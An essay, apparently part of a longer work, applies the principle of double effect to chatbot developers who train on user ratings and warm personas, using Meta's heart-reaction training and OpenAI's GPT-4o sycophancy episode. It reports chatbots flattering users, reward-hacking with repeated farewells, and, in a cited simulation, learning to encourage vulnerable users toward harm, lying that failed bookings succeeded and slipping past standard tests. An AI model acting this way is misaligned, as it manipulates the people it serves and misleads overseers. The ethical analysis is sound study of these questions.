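# When optimizing for user approval counts as intending the emotions it produces

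## User ratings, persona instructions and the principle of double effect

Chatbot companies train their chatbots partly on users' reactions, and many also write instructions that give the chatbot a warm or friendly character. Some users become attached or grateful to the chatbot. The company may have wanted those emotions, or it may only have expected them while pursuing something else, such as answers that people find useful. Many moral philosophers think this difference matters. The best-known version of this idea is the principle of double effect, the view that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to intend it as a means or an end.

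The principle here concerns the decisions of a chatbot's developer, meaning the people or company who set the chatbot's training objective, write its instructions and decide on its release. What the chatbot itself intends, if anything, is a separate question.

### The case of GPT-4o

OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to its statement *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, using training that gave these ratings an additional role. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw the update because the model now flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI later named emotional over-reliance as one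 of its concerns in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Attachment to GPT-4o began before that update and continued after it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement with the chatbot started to rise on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in May 2024, shortly after the model came out. In August 2025 OpenAI made a newer model, GPT-5, the default, and users protested under the tag #keep4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), they described the old model as a companion and a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as "cold" and "soulless". OpenAI (2026) said that it had brought GPT-4o back after some paying users said they preferred its conversational style, and that it would retire the model for good on 13 February 2026. More than 21,000 people signed a petition against the retirement, and one woman told the BBC that she was in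 tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, as Small (2026) reported in *Entrepreneur*. By then only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though that is still a large number of people for a service of ChatGPT's size.

None of this proves that the ratings caused the attachment, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year and also changed how it handled memory. If the ratings did contribute, did OpenAI intend for some users to become attached, or did it at most foresee this? And does the answer change what the company was permitted to do?

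### How approval becomes a training objective

An approval signal is any user action recorded as liking a response, such as a thumbs-up or a heart reaction. Training a model on this signal takes three steps, which *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes for Meta's chatbot, Meta AI.

The developer first chooses a signal. The Meta team considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and listed other options, including whether the user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. They chose the heart, which a user leaves by pressing on a message. There were enough hearts overall, they were clearly positive, and they correlated more closely than thumbs-up ratings did with retention, the share of users who come back after a set period.

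Next the developer builds a reward model, which learns to predict the signal. The team collected a million responses from real conversations and labelled each one 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not, whether the user had disliked the response or just hadn't reacted. Users leave hearts on only about one message in a thousand, so the team enriched the data until responses with hearts made up a tenth of it. The team then trained a language model on these examples to estimate the probability that a proposed reply would receive a heart, given the conversation so far.

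The chatbot is then trained to produce replies that score highly. It writes several candidate replies to a prompt (four, in Meta's case), the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make replies like the highest-scoring one more likely. Over thousands of rounds, these small adjustments change the chatbot's manner. Besides hearts, Han and colleagues also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, with fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and compared versions of the chatbot in which hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

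The team tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. Users gave hearts 9.7% more often at the lower weight and 28% more often at the higher one. The larger gain is still modest, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. The replies had become more cheerful, and the gains were greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. One would expect attachment to form in these conversations, although the team measured only reactions, not attachment.

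Developers have usually relied instead on paid annotators, who follow written guidelines and typically compare two responses and pick the better one. A user who taps a heart has no guidelines and approves a single response, usually without giving a reason. Users also tend not to reward refusals, even appropriate ones, and the Meta team found that their reward model sometimes marked down appropriate refusals as a result. More important for the moral question, the user who rates a reply is a party to the conversation and may be the very person who is becoming attached, while an annotator judges the exchange as a piece of work. If attachment makes someone more likely to tap the heart, the ratings will partly reflect attachment, whether or not anyone at the company had it in mind.

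### How a persona instruction works

A persona instruction is text that a developer gives a chatbot to set its character, tone or relationship to the user. It might tell the chatbot to be playful, or to act as the user's friend. The developer places the text before the conversation, and the model processes it along with the user's words each time it generates a reply. The developer can change the persona by editing a few sentences, without retraining the model.

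The April 2025 episode shows that a chatbot's instructions can be changed faster than its trained model can be replaced. Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the trouble. Going back to the previously trained version took about 24 hours more. Instructions are also easier to override, since a user can ask the chatbot to behave differently. So when Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) wanted to hold a chatbot's warmth at a fixed level for an experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they altered the model's internal activity directly instead of relying on prompts.

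Persona instructions and training on user ratings leave different evidence of what a developer wanted. An instruction telling a chatbot to be the user's friend is a sentence that someone at the company wrote and others can read, while a weight of 0.3 on heart reactions doesn't specify an emotion.

### Attachment, gratitude and liking an answer

Attachment is a lasting emotional bond in which the user seeks the chatbot's company and is distressed by its loss. The idea comes from developmental psychology. Ainsworth, in *Attachments Beyond Infancy* (1989), described an attachment figure as someone no one else can wholly replace. The attached person wants to stay close, feels distress at an unexplained separation and pleasure at reunion, grieves if the loss is permanent, and looks to the relationship for security and comfort. The protests over GPT-4o fit this description rather well, since OpenAI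 offered those users a newer model and they did not accept it as a replacement. Ainsworth added that such a bond belongs to the individual and not to the pair. A person can therefore be attached to something that has no bond with them.

A person who feels gratitude for a benefit credits the giver with goodwill, though people also say they are grateful that it did not rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* distinguishes being grateful *that* something happened, which amounts to being glad of it, from being grateful *to* someone for doing it. Only the second involves beliefs about a benefactor, for instance that she is kind or that she cares. Most philosophers hold that such gratitude is called for only when the benefactor is an agent who acted intentionally. Sean McAleer, one of the few who disagree, gives the example of a prospector who finds gold and says he is grateful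 to the mountain. Tony Manela replies that the prospector is just glad he found gold there.

Some users who thank a chatbot are in the prospector's position, and others are just being polite. But a user who believes the chatbot helped because it cares about her is grateful in the full sense, even if the belief is false.

Both emotions differ from the momentary pleasure in an answer that a rating roughly captures. Users can like a correct answer without being attached to the chatbot, and Meta's reviewers found hearts on factual answers that users took to be correct, as well as on encouraging messages and friendly farewells.

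The best evidence that liking a chatbot and being attached to it can diverge comes from an experiment by Kirk and colleagues. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations, the main measure of attachment, averaged about 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose more steeply with them over the month. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and a weekly question about sadness is a weak measure of lasting attachment. Still, first-day ratings would have favoured the warm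 chatbot without revealing the later distress. Kirk and colleagues observe that developers typically train on preferences from single interactions.

### From self-defence to four conditions

Accounts of the principle of double effect usually begin with the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. In the *Summa Theologica*, under the question *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, he observes that one act can have two effects, one intended and the other "beside the intention". A man who fights off an attacker intends to save his own life, and the attacker's death may be beside his intention. The defence is then lawful if he uses no more force than he needs. Aquinas allows only those with public authority, such as soldiers, to intend to kill in self-defence, and they must act for the common good.

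Scholars dispute whether Aquinas was stating the modern principle at all. The Jesuit theologian Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), traces the dispute to the word "intend". If it covers only a person's ultimate aim, Aquinas would permit a man to choose his attacker's death as a way of saving himself, which the modern principle forbids. Mangan argued that the word also covers the steps a person takes towards the aim. Few companies could want a chatbot user's attachment for its own sake, rather than for something it brings, such as retention or revenue. On the narrow reading, then, almost no developer would intend it. The modern principle uses the wider reading, so an agent also intends the means, which are the effects the agent counts on to reach the goal. An effect that the agent expects but does not count on is a side effect.

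Mangan's version permits an action with a good and a bad effect when four conditions hold together:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

Collecting ratings and writing a friendly instruction would normally pass the first condition. The dispute about developers therefore falls mostly on the other three.

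Philosophers usually illustrate the principle with two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. Both may expect the same number of deaths with the same certainty, but only the terror bomber's plan depends on those deaths. On the usual view, this is why only the tactical bomber may go ahead. The consequences of user attachment are far less grave, but a developer who wants users attached so that they keep paying has a plan with the same structure as the terror bomber's. A developer who wants clearer answers, and expects some users to become attached as a side effect, is closer to the tactical bomber.

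Traditional Catholic teaching absolutely forbids causing such harm as a means to a good end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* also describes a secular form, in which a reason that justifies causing a harm as a side effect might not justify causing the same harm as a means. This milder form suits chatbots better because most of the harms in question are far less serious than death. Some philosophers question both forms because they doubt that an agent's intentions affect what is permissible.

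The encyclopedia also requires the agent to try to minimize the harm he foresees and to look for less harmful alternatives, which Mangan's list does not state. Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, argued that the agent has to accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to spare the people he would otherwise harm. For a developer, that might mean accepting a lower approval score. If Meta had found that the version with the 28% gain also made users more attached in a way that was bad for them, Walzer's argument would have been a reason to settle for the version with the 9.7% gain, or for no gain.

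### Two misreadings

Under the principle of double effect, agents are still responsible for harms they foresee but do not intend, though people sometimes take the principle to permit all such harms. A doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for the pain of kidney stones cannot defend himself by saying that he aimed only to relieve the pain, because the relief does not come close to justifying the death. A tactical bomber is also responsible for the civilians he kills, even if he does not intend their deaths. Similarly, a developer who shows that users' attachment was a side effect has answered one objection but must still show that the benefit was worth the harm and that there was no gentler way to achieve it.

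Intending a harm is not always wrong. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life intends the damage as a means of saving the patient, and may deeply regret it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a dentist who probes a tooth and asks the patient to say where it hurts. She intends to cause pain because it helps her locate the problem. In both examples, the person harmed also benefits and would ordinarily have agreed to the treatment. Something similar could be true of a chatbot that a developer designs to form a bond with isolated people for their own good. Proof that the developer intended the bond would mean that the design needed a stronger justification, but would not settle whether it was wrong.

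### What a judgment has to establish

The principle of double effect applies only if the emotion is in some respect a bad effect. According to the encyclopedia, it does not apply when an earlier death would benefit a dying patient and the patient agrees that it would, because there is no harm for the doctor to avoid intending. Similarly, a developer who hopes good answers will please users needs no excuse for that hope.

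Attachment meets this threshold fairly easily, because distress at loss is part of its definition and the developer can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did. Whether the attachment is bad on the whole is a separate question. Gratitude is a harder case. When it does harm, this is probably because the user mistakenly believes the chatbot has goodwill, or because gratitude makes the user easier to exploit. Neither need be true of someone thankful for an evening's help with a tax form.

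Anyone judging a particular release or instruction does best to start with what the developer chose, what it knew at the time, and what users came to feel. These facts help show whether the emotion was a means to the developer's goal or a side effect. Sometimes they don't settle the question, because approval and emotion are so closely related that aiming at one looks like aiming at both, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. The next question is who decided, since one team may choose the training signal, another may write the persona and a third may approve the release, and one team's intention is not automatically shared by the others. The last question is proportionality, which requires that the good sought be great enough to justify the harm and that the harm be kept as small as possible. It comes last because, on the milder form of the principle, the good must be greater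 when the emotion was a means.

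## What the developer chose and what it knew

A company rarely writes down that it wants users to become attached to its chatbot. One has to infer what it was trying to do from the choices it made, the reasons it gave for them and what it knew at the time.

A developer's choice of approval signal can be evidence of what it intended, because a team that compares several signals usually has to explain why it prefers one. Two teams might train on thumbs-up ratings in the same way but with different plans. One uses the ratings because users tend to give them to correct answers, and the other because users who give them tend to come back the next day. The weight a developer puts on the signal also suggests what it would sacrifice for more approval.

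Outsiders can learn more from a company's release criteria than from its stated aims. If a company would hold back a version that users liked less, but has no test that would lead it to hold back one that left users dependent, it has made approval a goal. It may not want dependence, but it has no procedure for avoiding it. The metrics that staff watch during a trial can also show what the company is aiming for. Warnings are instead evidence of what the company knew, and a company can know that an effect is coming without wanting it.

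### Four degrees of foresight

A developer that did not aim at an effect may still have known about it, or may have had some reason to know. Four cases are worth keeping apart:

- The developer foresees the effect as practically certain.
- The developer foresees it as likely, or at least as a real risk.
- Nobody at the company notices the effect, although a competent team with the same information would have.
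- Someone at the company suspects the effect, and the company deliberately does not look into it.

Because so many people use these products, a developer can be practically certain that some users will become attached, even if it considers this very unlikely for any particular user. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, according to the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). With 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 1.2 million people.

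None of the four cases amounts to intending the effect. The tactical bomber may be certain that civilians will die without intending their deaths. But how much a developer foresaw changes what it has to answer for. If it foresaw a harm, it needed a good enough reason to go ahead. If it merely failed to notice the harm, the natural complaint is that it was careless, and the principle of double effect hardly applies, since it concerns harms that people cause knowingly.

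It is harder to classify a company that deliberately avoids checking for emotional effects. It would be odd if a company could reduce its responsibility by refusing to check, so it seems fair to treat it as having foreseen whatever it suspected. But a company may also have failed to check because it suspected nothing or had many other things to test. Showing that it avoided checking on purpose requires evidence both that it suspected an effect and that it decided not to look.

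### Meta's choice of heart reactions

Meta's team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. To test this, Han and colleagues checked whether people were still using Meta AI eight to fourteen days after their first day, controlling for how much they used it that day. People who left hearts were more likely to still be using it, while those who left thumbs-down ratings were less likely.

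The correlation does not show that a chatbot that earned more hearts would keep more users, because people who already liked the product may have been more likely both to leave hearts and to stay. But the team wrote that the correlation justified making hearts a primary signal, so retention played some part in the plan, though it is less clear what part. The team said the true objective was to give people "utility, delight, and trust", and they treated return visits as evidence of satisfaction. Meta also makes money when people keep using its products, and a team that cared only about that would have had the same reason to choose hearts.

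The team also knew that hearts clustered in what it called "AI bonding", along with recommendations and personal writing. Replies that scored highly with the finished reward model tended to be emotional and empathetic, and one ended by telling the user to "know you're loved". The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the team thought it would probably be useful only for tone and style. The team wanted a manner that people liked, which rules out one innocent explanation, that it trained on hearts to get more accurate answers.

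When Meta gave hearts a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and the average helpfulness score fell by about 4%. At a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. The smaller gain is rather uncertain, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. In both versions, the rate of unsafe responses to test prompts rose from 11.4% to just under 13%. Safety also had a weight of 0.3, but this doesn't mean that Meta valued hearts and safety equally, because each reward model has its own scale and was trained on its own set of prompts.

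The training also made the chatbot say goodbye more often, because messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. "Bye" appeared in 0.72% of its replies without hearts in the training, 2% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one. At the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The team called this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. They considered the lower weight a healthy balance between hearts and helpfulness, and said that behavior like the farewells put a hard limit on how much weight they could give hearts.

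Some of these results are hard to reconcile with a plan by the developer to keep people talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them, and they tended to bring conversations to an end. In one of the team's examples, a user says they are having a bad day. The ordinary reply ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the reply that scored higher ends with a list of places to find support.

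On the other hand, the team treated the farewells as a fault, and long-term engagement was apparently one of their worries. (They wrote that the farewells might improve short-term preference "at the benefit of" engagement, but seem to mean "at the expense of".) Short conversations do not rule out attachment either. People may be more likely to miss a friend who says a warm goodbye and promises to be there when needed than one who keeps asking questions.

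Han and colleagues measured hearts, helpfulness, safety, refusals and tone, but did not report looking for attachment. An internal review board judged that the research posed minimal risk to users. Han and colleagues also recommended using the reward model, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety, to decide which future versions to release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had predicted the change in hearts with a correlation of 0.95, so Meta could use it to stop any version that users would like less. A version that made lonely users more attached could have passed both the reward model and the other checks.

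On this evidence, the team could at least have foreseen that users would become attached. It found that hearts clustered in "AI bonding", and then that training on hearts worked best in companionship. These findings gave the team most of what it needed to ask whether users were becoming attached, and perhaps someone did ask. But nothing in the published account suggests that the team suspected a problem and decided not to check, and it would be unfair to infer this from the missing measurement alone.

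### What researchers had shown by 2024

By then, researchers had warned about training chatbots on user ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when some users reward a chatbot for bad behaviour. The users were simulated, since repeatedly releasing such a chatbot to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Another copy of it played most of the users, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the rest.

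In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users and received the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a method that uses ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between two. This made replies like the approved ones more likely and those like the disapproved ones less likely. They repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

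The experiments used four settings, including one that resembled therapy and one in which users wanted to book a ticket. In the therapy setting, users felt drawn to something harmful, such as drugs, and approved if the chatbot encouraged them, which it learned to do within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the chatbot learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, because users reacted badly to news of an error.

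Realistically, not everyone seeking support would reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a minority of users who did. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot also targeted these users in a version that did not tell it they were gullible.

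The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was gone. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training helped more. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the chatbot before and after training.

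Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small system. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which feedback from real people on lower-stakes tasks taught a model to mislead them. But the users in Williams and colleagues' own experiment were artificial, and the researchers wrote vulnerability, including dependence on the chatbot, into their descriptions from the start. The experiment therefore gave developers evidence that training on ratings can teach a chatbot to exploit dependence, but not that such training makes people dependent.

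Meta's live test is a partial comparison with real users, and its results were much milder. The chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye too often. Meta's team kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety throughout, which may have helped. But they mostly reported averages over all users or over types of conversation, and harm to one user in fifty could easily leave an average almost unchanged. Any developer who had read Williams and colleagues would have had reason to check the most vulnerable users separately before relying on overall approval.

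### Warnings at OpenAI before April 2025

Much of the public evidence about what OpenAI knew comes from the *New York Times* investigation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries spoke to more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymously, and published after several families had sued the company. People who recall a warning after it has come true may remember it as clearer than it was, so it helps to establish when each warning was given and what it was about.

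The earliest evidence of what OpenAI knew dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Replika, an app for creating AI friends, was then using OpenAI's language model, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety. OpenAI's staff argued about this in memos and on Slack. Some thought Replika was too risky a customer, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, later said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

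This is good evidence that people at OpenAI knew users could become attached to a chatbot built for companionship. In 2020 they could still reasonably have thought that a general assistant would be different, but by 2024 this was less plausible. That year OpenAI gave outside testers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. The testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then studied users' emotional well-being by surveying more than 4,000 people and running a month-long trial with 981. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. That may be partly because lonely or troubled people use it more.

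A more direct sign came in March 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a series of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the emails brought the matter to the company's attention.

So by April 2025 OpenAI could be practically certain that some people would become attached to ChatGPT, though it could not have known how much one more update would add. In its post about the episode, OpenAI said that it had not seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as much even a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The scale may well have been new, but it is hard to say the same of the risk, which staff had been discussing for nearly five years.

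### The decision to release the April update

OpenAI said it meant the update to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and effective. It has not said in its posts on the episode how much weight users' ratings had in the training. According to OpenAI, several changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings likely made this worse, it said, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report an internal finding that the teams had put too much weight in training on conversations that users liked.

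OpenAI also used an approval signal besides thumbs ratings. A February 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, reprinted by To Vima, says that the company had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their preferences. This helps explain why users liked the model so much before April 2025. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), an earlier article from the same newspaper, quotes someone who worked on the model calling the resulting rise in daily users a "wow" bump.

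The blogger ziyunli, in a post under the same title, quotes more of that article. According to these passages, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user preferences had shown little improvement in science or reasoning on internal tests. Engineers kept using the preference signals because the model was popular with users, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make it unsafe. If so, OpenAI kept the signals because people liked the model and used it more, and it can't easily say that it did so to make the model more capable.

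The release criteria support the same conclusion. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT. Engineers produced many candidate versions, kept those that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tested a handful on real users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Meta's team used the same reasoning, and it has the same weakness, since people also come back to things they are attached to. OpenAI had more reason than most companies to worry about this because of what it had learned about its heaviest users.

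OpenAI and the newspaper disagree about the last warning before the release. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, during its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts may be accurate, if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but did not record it as a formal finding. The difference matters morally because, if the newspaper is right, someone at OpenAI foresaw that flattery was likely, whereas if OpenAI is right, the company may only have failed to recognize what its testers were noticing.

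Several facts bear on whether OpenAI deliberately avoided looking. It had no test for sycophancy at release, although its published guidelines prohibited sycophancy in the model. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process, and its investigators searched conversations for fraud and foreign influence but not yet for psychological distress. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing that same month.

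All this makes OpenAI look hurried, and it had been warned often enough to know better. It is best described as having known of a risk and released the update without checking for it. None of these accounts describes a decision to avoid finding out. OpenAI was already working on a test for sycophancy and had chosen to study its users' emotional well-being with outside researchers, which suggests that it wanted to know.

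There is also some evidence that OpenAI did not want the model to behave as it did. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it", and pointed to the section of its guidelines on sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's first statement, likewise referred to "unintended side effects" of trying to make the chatbot useful and supportive. This evidence is fairly convincing about flattery but less so about attachment, since a company can dislike flattery and still want people to feel close to its product. Over the years, the team responsible for tone had helped turn ChatGPT, presumably on purpose, from a cautious robot into what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call "a warm, empathetic friend".

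### Later decisions, made with more knowledge

When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March 2025, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Altman complained that recent updates, including GG, had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI knew about this flaw but accepted it because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Those gains had nothing to do with how warm or flattering the model was, so the flattery looks much more like a foreseen side effect in the return to GG than in the release of HH. OpenAI also knew less when it made this decision than it might now seem, because most of the press reports about users with delusions came later, as did the lawsuits.

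OpenAI gave no warning when it replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025. The technology newsletter *Platformer* observed in *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* that the lack of warning made the loss worse for users. One user wrote on Reddit that the old model "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back.

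From this point on, if not earlier, OpenAI knew that withdrawing the model would hurt some users and that keeping it would prolong their attachment. Altman seemed aware of the danger. That month, according to Fortune (2025), he said that OpenAI would try to let people use ChatGPT as they wished, but not so much that users in fragile mental states "get exploited accidentally". Such harm could still be accidental in the sense of unintended, but not in the sense of unforeseen, because the chief executive had just described it.

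OpenAI may have brought GPT-4o back out of kindness to people who were grieving, to keep paying customers, since only subscribers got the model back, or for both reasons. Its later decisions are better evidence of its plans. OpenAI says that users' feedback about GPT-4o, including their liking for its warmth, directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company was now openly seeking warmth, knowing that some of the people who had asked for it were attached. Unlike training warmth into everyone's chatbot, a setting leaves the choice to the user, but someone who is already attached may not be the best judge of how warm the chatbot should be.

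In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals that included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In early December Altman called for improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now enjoy the benefits.

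This decision deserves a stricter judgment than the one in April. By December OpenAI had seen what giving user reactions too much weight could do, had estimated how many users might be too attached, and faced several lawsuits over deaths. It had also introduced safeguards, and outside experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer. If Altman sincerely believed that these had removed most of the danger, he foresaw a smaller risk than the history alone suggests. Whether that belief was justified depends on what OpenAI had measured. Researchers at MIT found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental-health crises much better than GPT-4o but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots, the failing most closely related to attachment.

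When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it expected some users to be upset, and staff had worked out how to announce the decision respectfully, according to people briefed on it who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. They also said that OpenAI was retiring the model partly because it had found the potential for harm difficult to contain. One user, Brandon Estrella, said that he cried at the news and that GPT-4o had once talked him out of a suicide attempt. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said that outside developers could keep using the model in their own products. Those developers would be choosing it after its history had become public.

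The dispute over what OpenAI knew has since moved further into the courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes new cases that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs brought against the company in one week of October 2026. These complaints came too late to have warned anyone in April 2025, but if the cases make internal messages from that spring public, they may show whether anyone at OpenAI expected HH to make people attached, and who heard about it before the release.

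## Testing whether the emotion is a means or a side effect

Even if we know what a developer chose and foresaw, we may not know whether users' attachment was part of its plan. Philosophers try to distinguish intended effects from expected ones by looking at how people plan and what they would do if things turned out differently. Computer scientists have turned the same idea into a calculation. The answer depends heavily on how much of the approval comes through users' feelings, which developers rarely measure.

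### Three marks of an intended effect

In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci quotes the philosopher Michael Bratman's detailed 1987 version of the two bombers example. Terror Bomber targets a school full of children. Strategic Bomber, who corresponds to the tactical bomber, attacks a munitions plant next to a school.

On Bratman's account, the two men differ in how they plan. Someone who intends an effect works out how to bring it about, rules out other plans that conflict with it, and adjusts if it doesn't happen. Terror Bomber has to find out when the school is full, and if someone evacuates it, he needs a new target. Strategic Bomber's plan works just as well with the school empty. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque built these three roles of intention into a formal theory of when an agent may drop a goal. They meant the theory partly for artificial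 agents.

All three marks apply to a team that tunes a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. If the team intends users to become attached, it will try to work out how to make that happen. It might test which greetings make people miss the chatbot, which requires some measure of attachment. A team that wants only approval may test the same greetings, but it will judge them only by the ratings.

Suppose someone proposes that the chatbot occasionally suggest calling a friend. A team that intends users to become attached to the chatbot has a reason to reject this even if ratings hold steady. If the team rejects it because ratings fell in a trial, it is protecting the ratings, and one still has to ask why they fell.

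Finally, suppose the ratings rise as the team hoped, but a survey finds that users are no fonder of the chatbot than before. A team that wanted attachment will keep working on the problem, while a team that wanted approval can stop. In all three situations, the evidence is best when approval or attachment changes without the other, because while they rise together the two teams behave in the same way.

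Someone can clearly intend an effect without showing the marks. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*, imagines a party guest whose mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray with nuts on it. The guest realizes that the enemy is fatally allergic to nuts and doesn't know they are there, so he passes the tray. The guest never looked for a way to kill his enemy, and he won't try again if the enemy declines the nuts, but he still intends to kill him. Liao is criticizing the marks as the philosopher Frances Kamm states them, which may be more demanding than Bratman meant.

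A team could intend attachment in the same opportunistic way. It might train a model to give clearer answers, notice during a trial that some users have become attached and come back more often, and release that version for that reason. The team never worked out how to produce attachment and might not bother to produce it again. So the marks are good evidence that a developer intended the emotion, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it did not.

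Di Nucci raises a different problem, which is that the two pilots may differ in their opportunities rather than in what they are willing to do. Bratman allowed that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option. Similarly, a company whose model gives excellent answers may not need users to become attached to it, while a rival with a weaker model may depend on their attachment. We can therefore infer little from the first company's plan about whether it would rely on attachment if it lost its lead.

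Di Nucci also asks what happens if both pilots believe that killing the children and destroying the plant would each weaken the enemy, and neither pilot can do one without the other. They have the same goal and the same beliefs, so it is hard to see how their intentions could differ. Many developers are in roughly this position. They believe that clear answers and warm feelings both raise ratings, and a single update produces both. Judging such an update requires asking how much each effect contributed to the decision.

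Bratman was interested mainly in the psychology. In a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he points out that people can accept the distinction between the bombers without giving it so much moral weight.

### The substitution test

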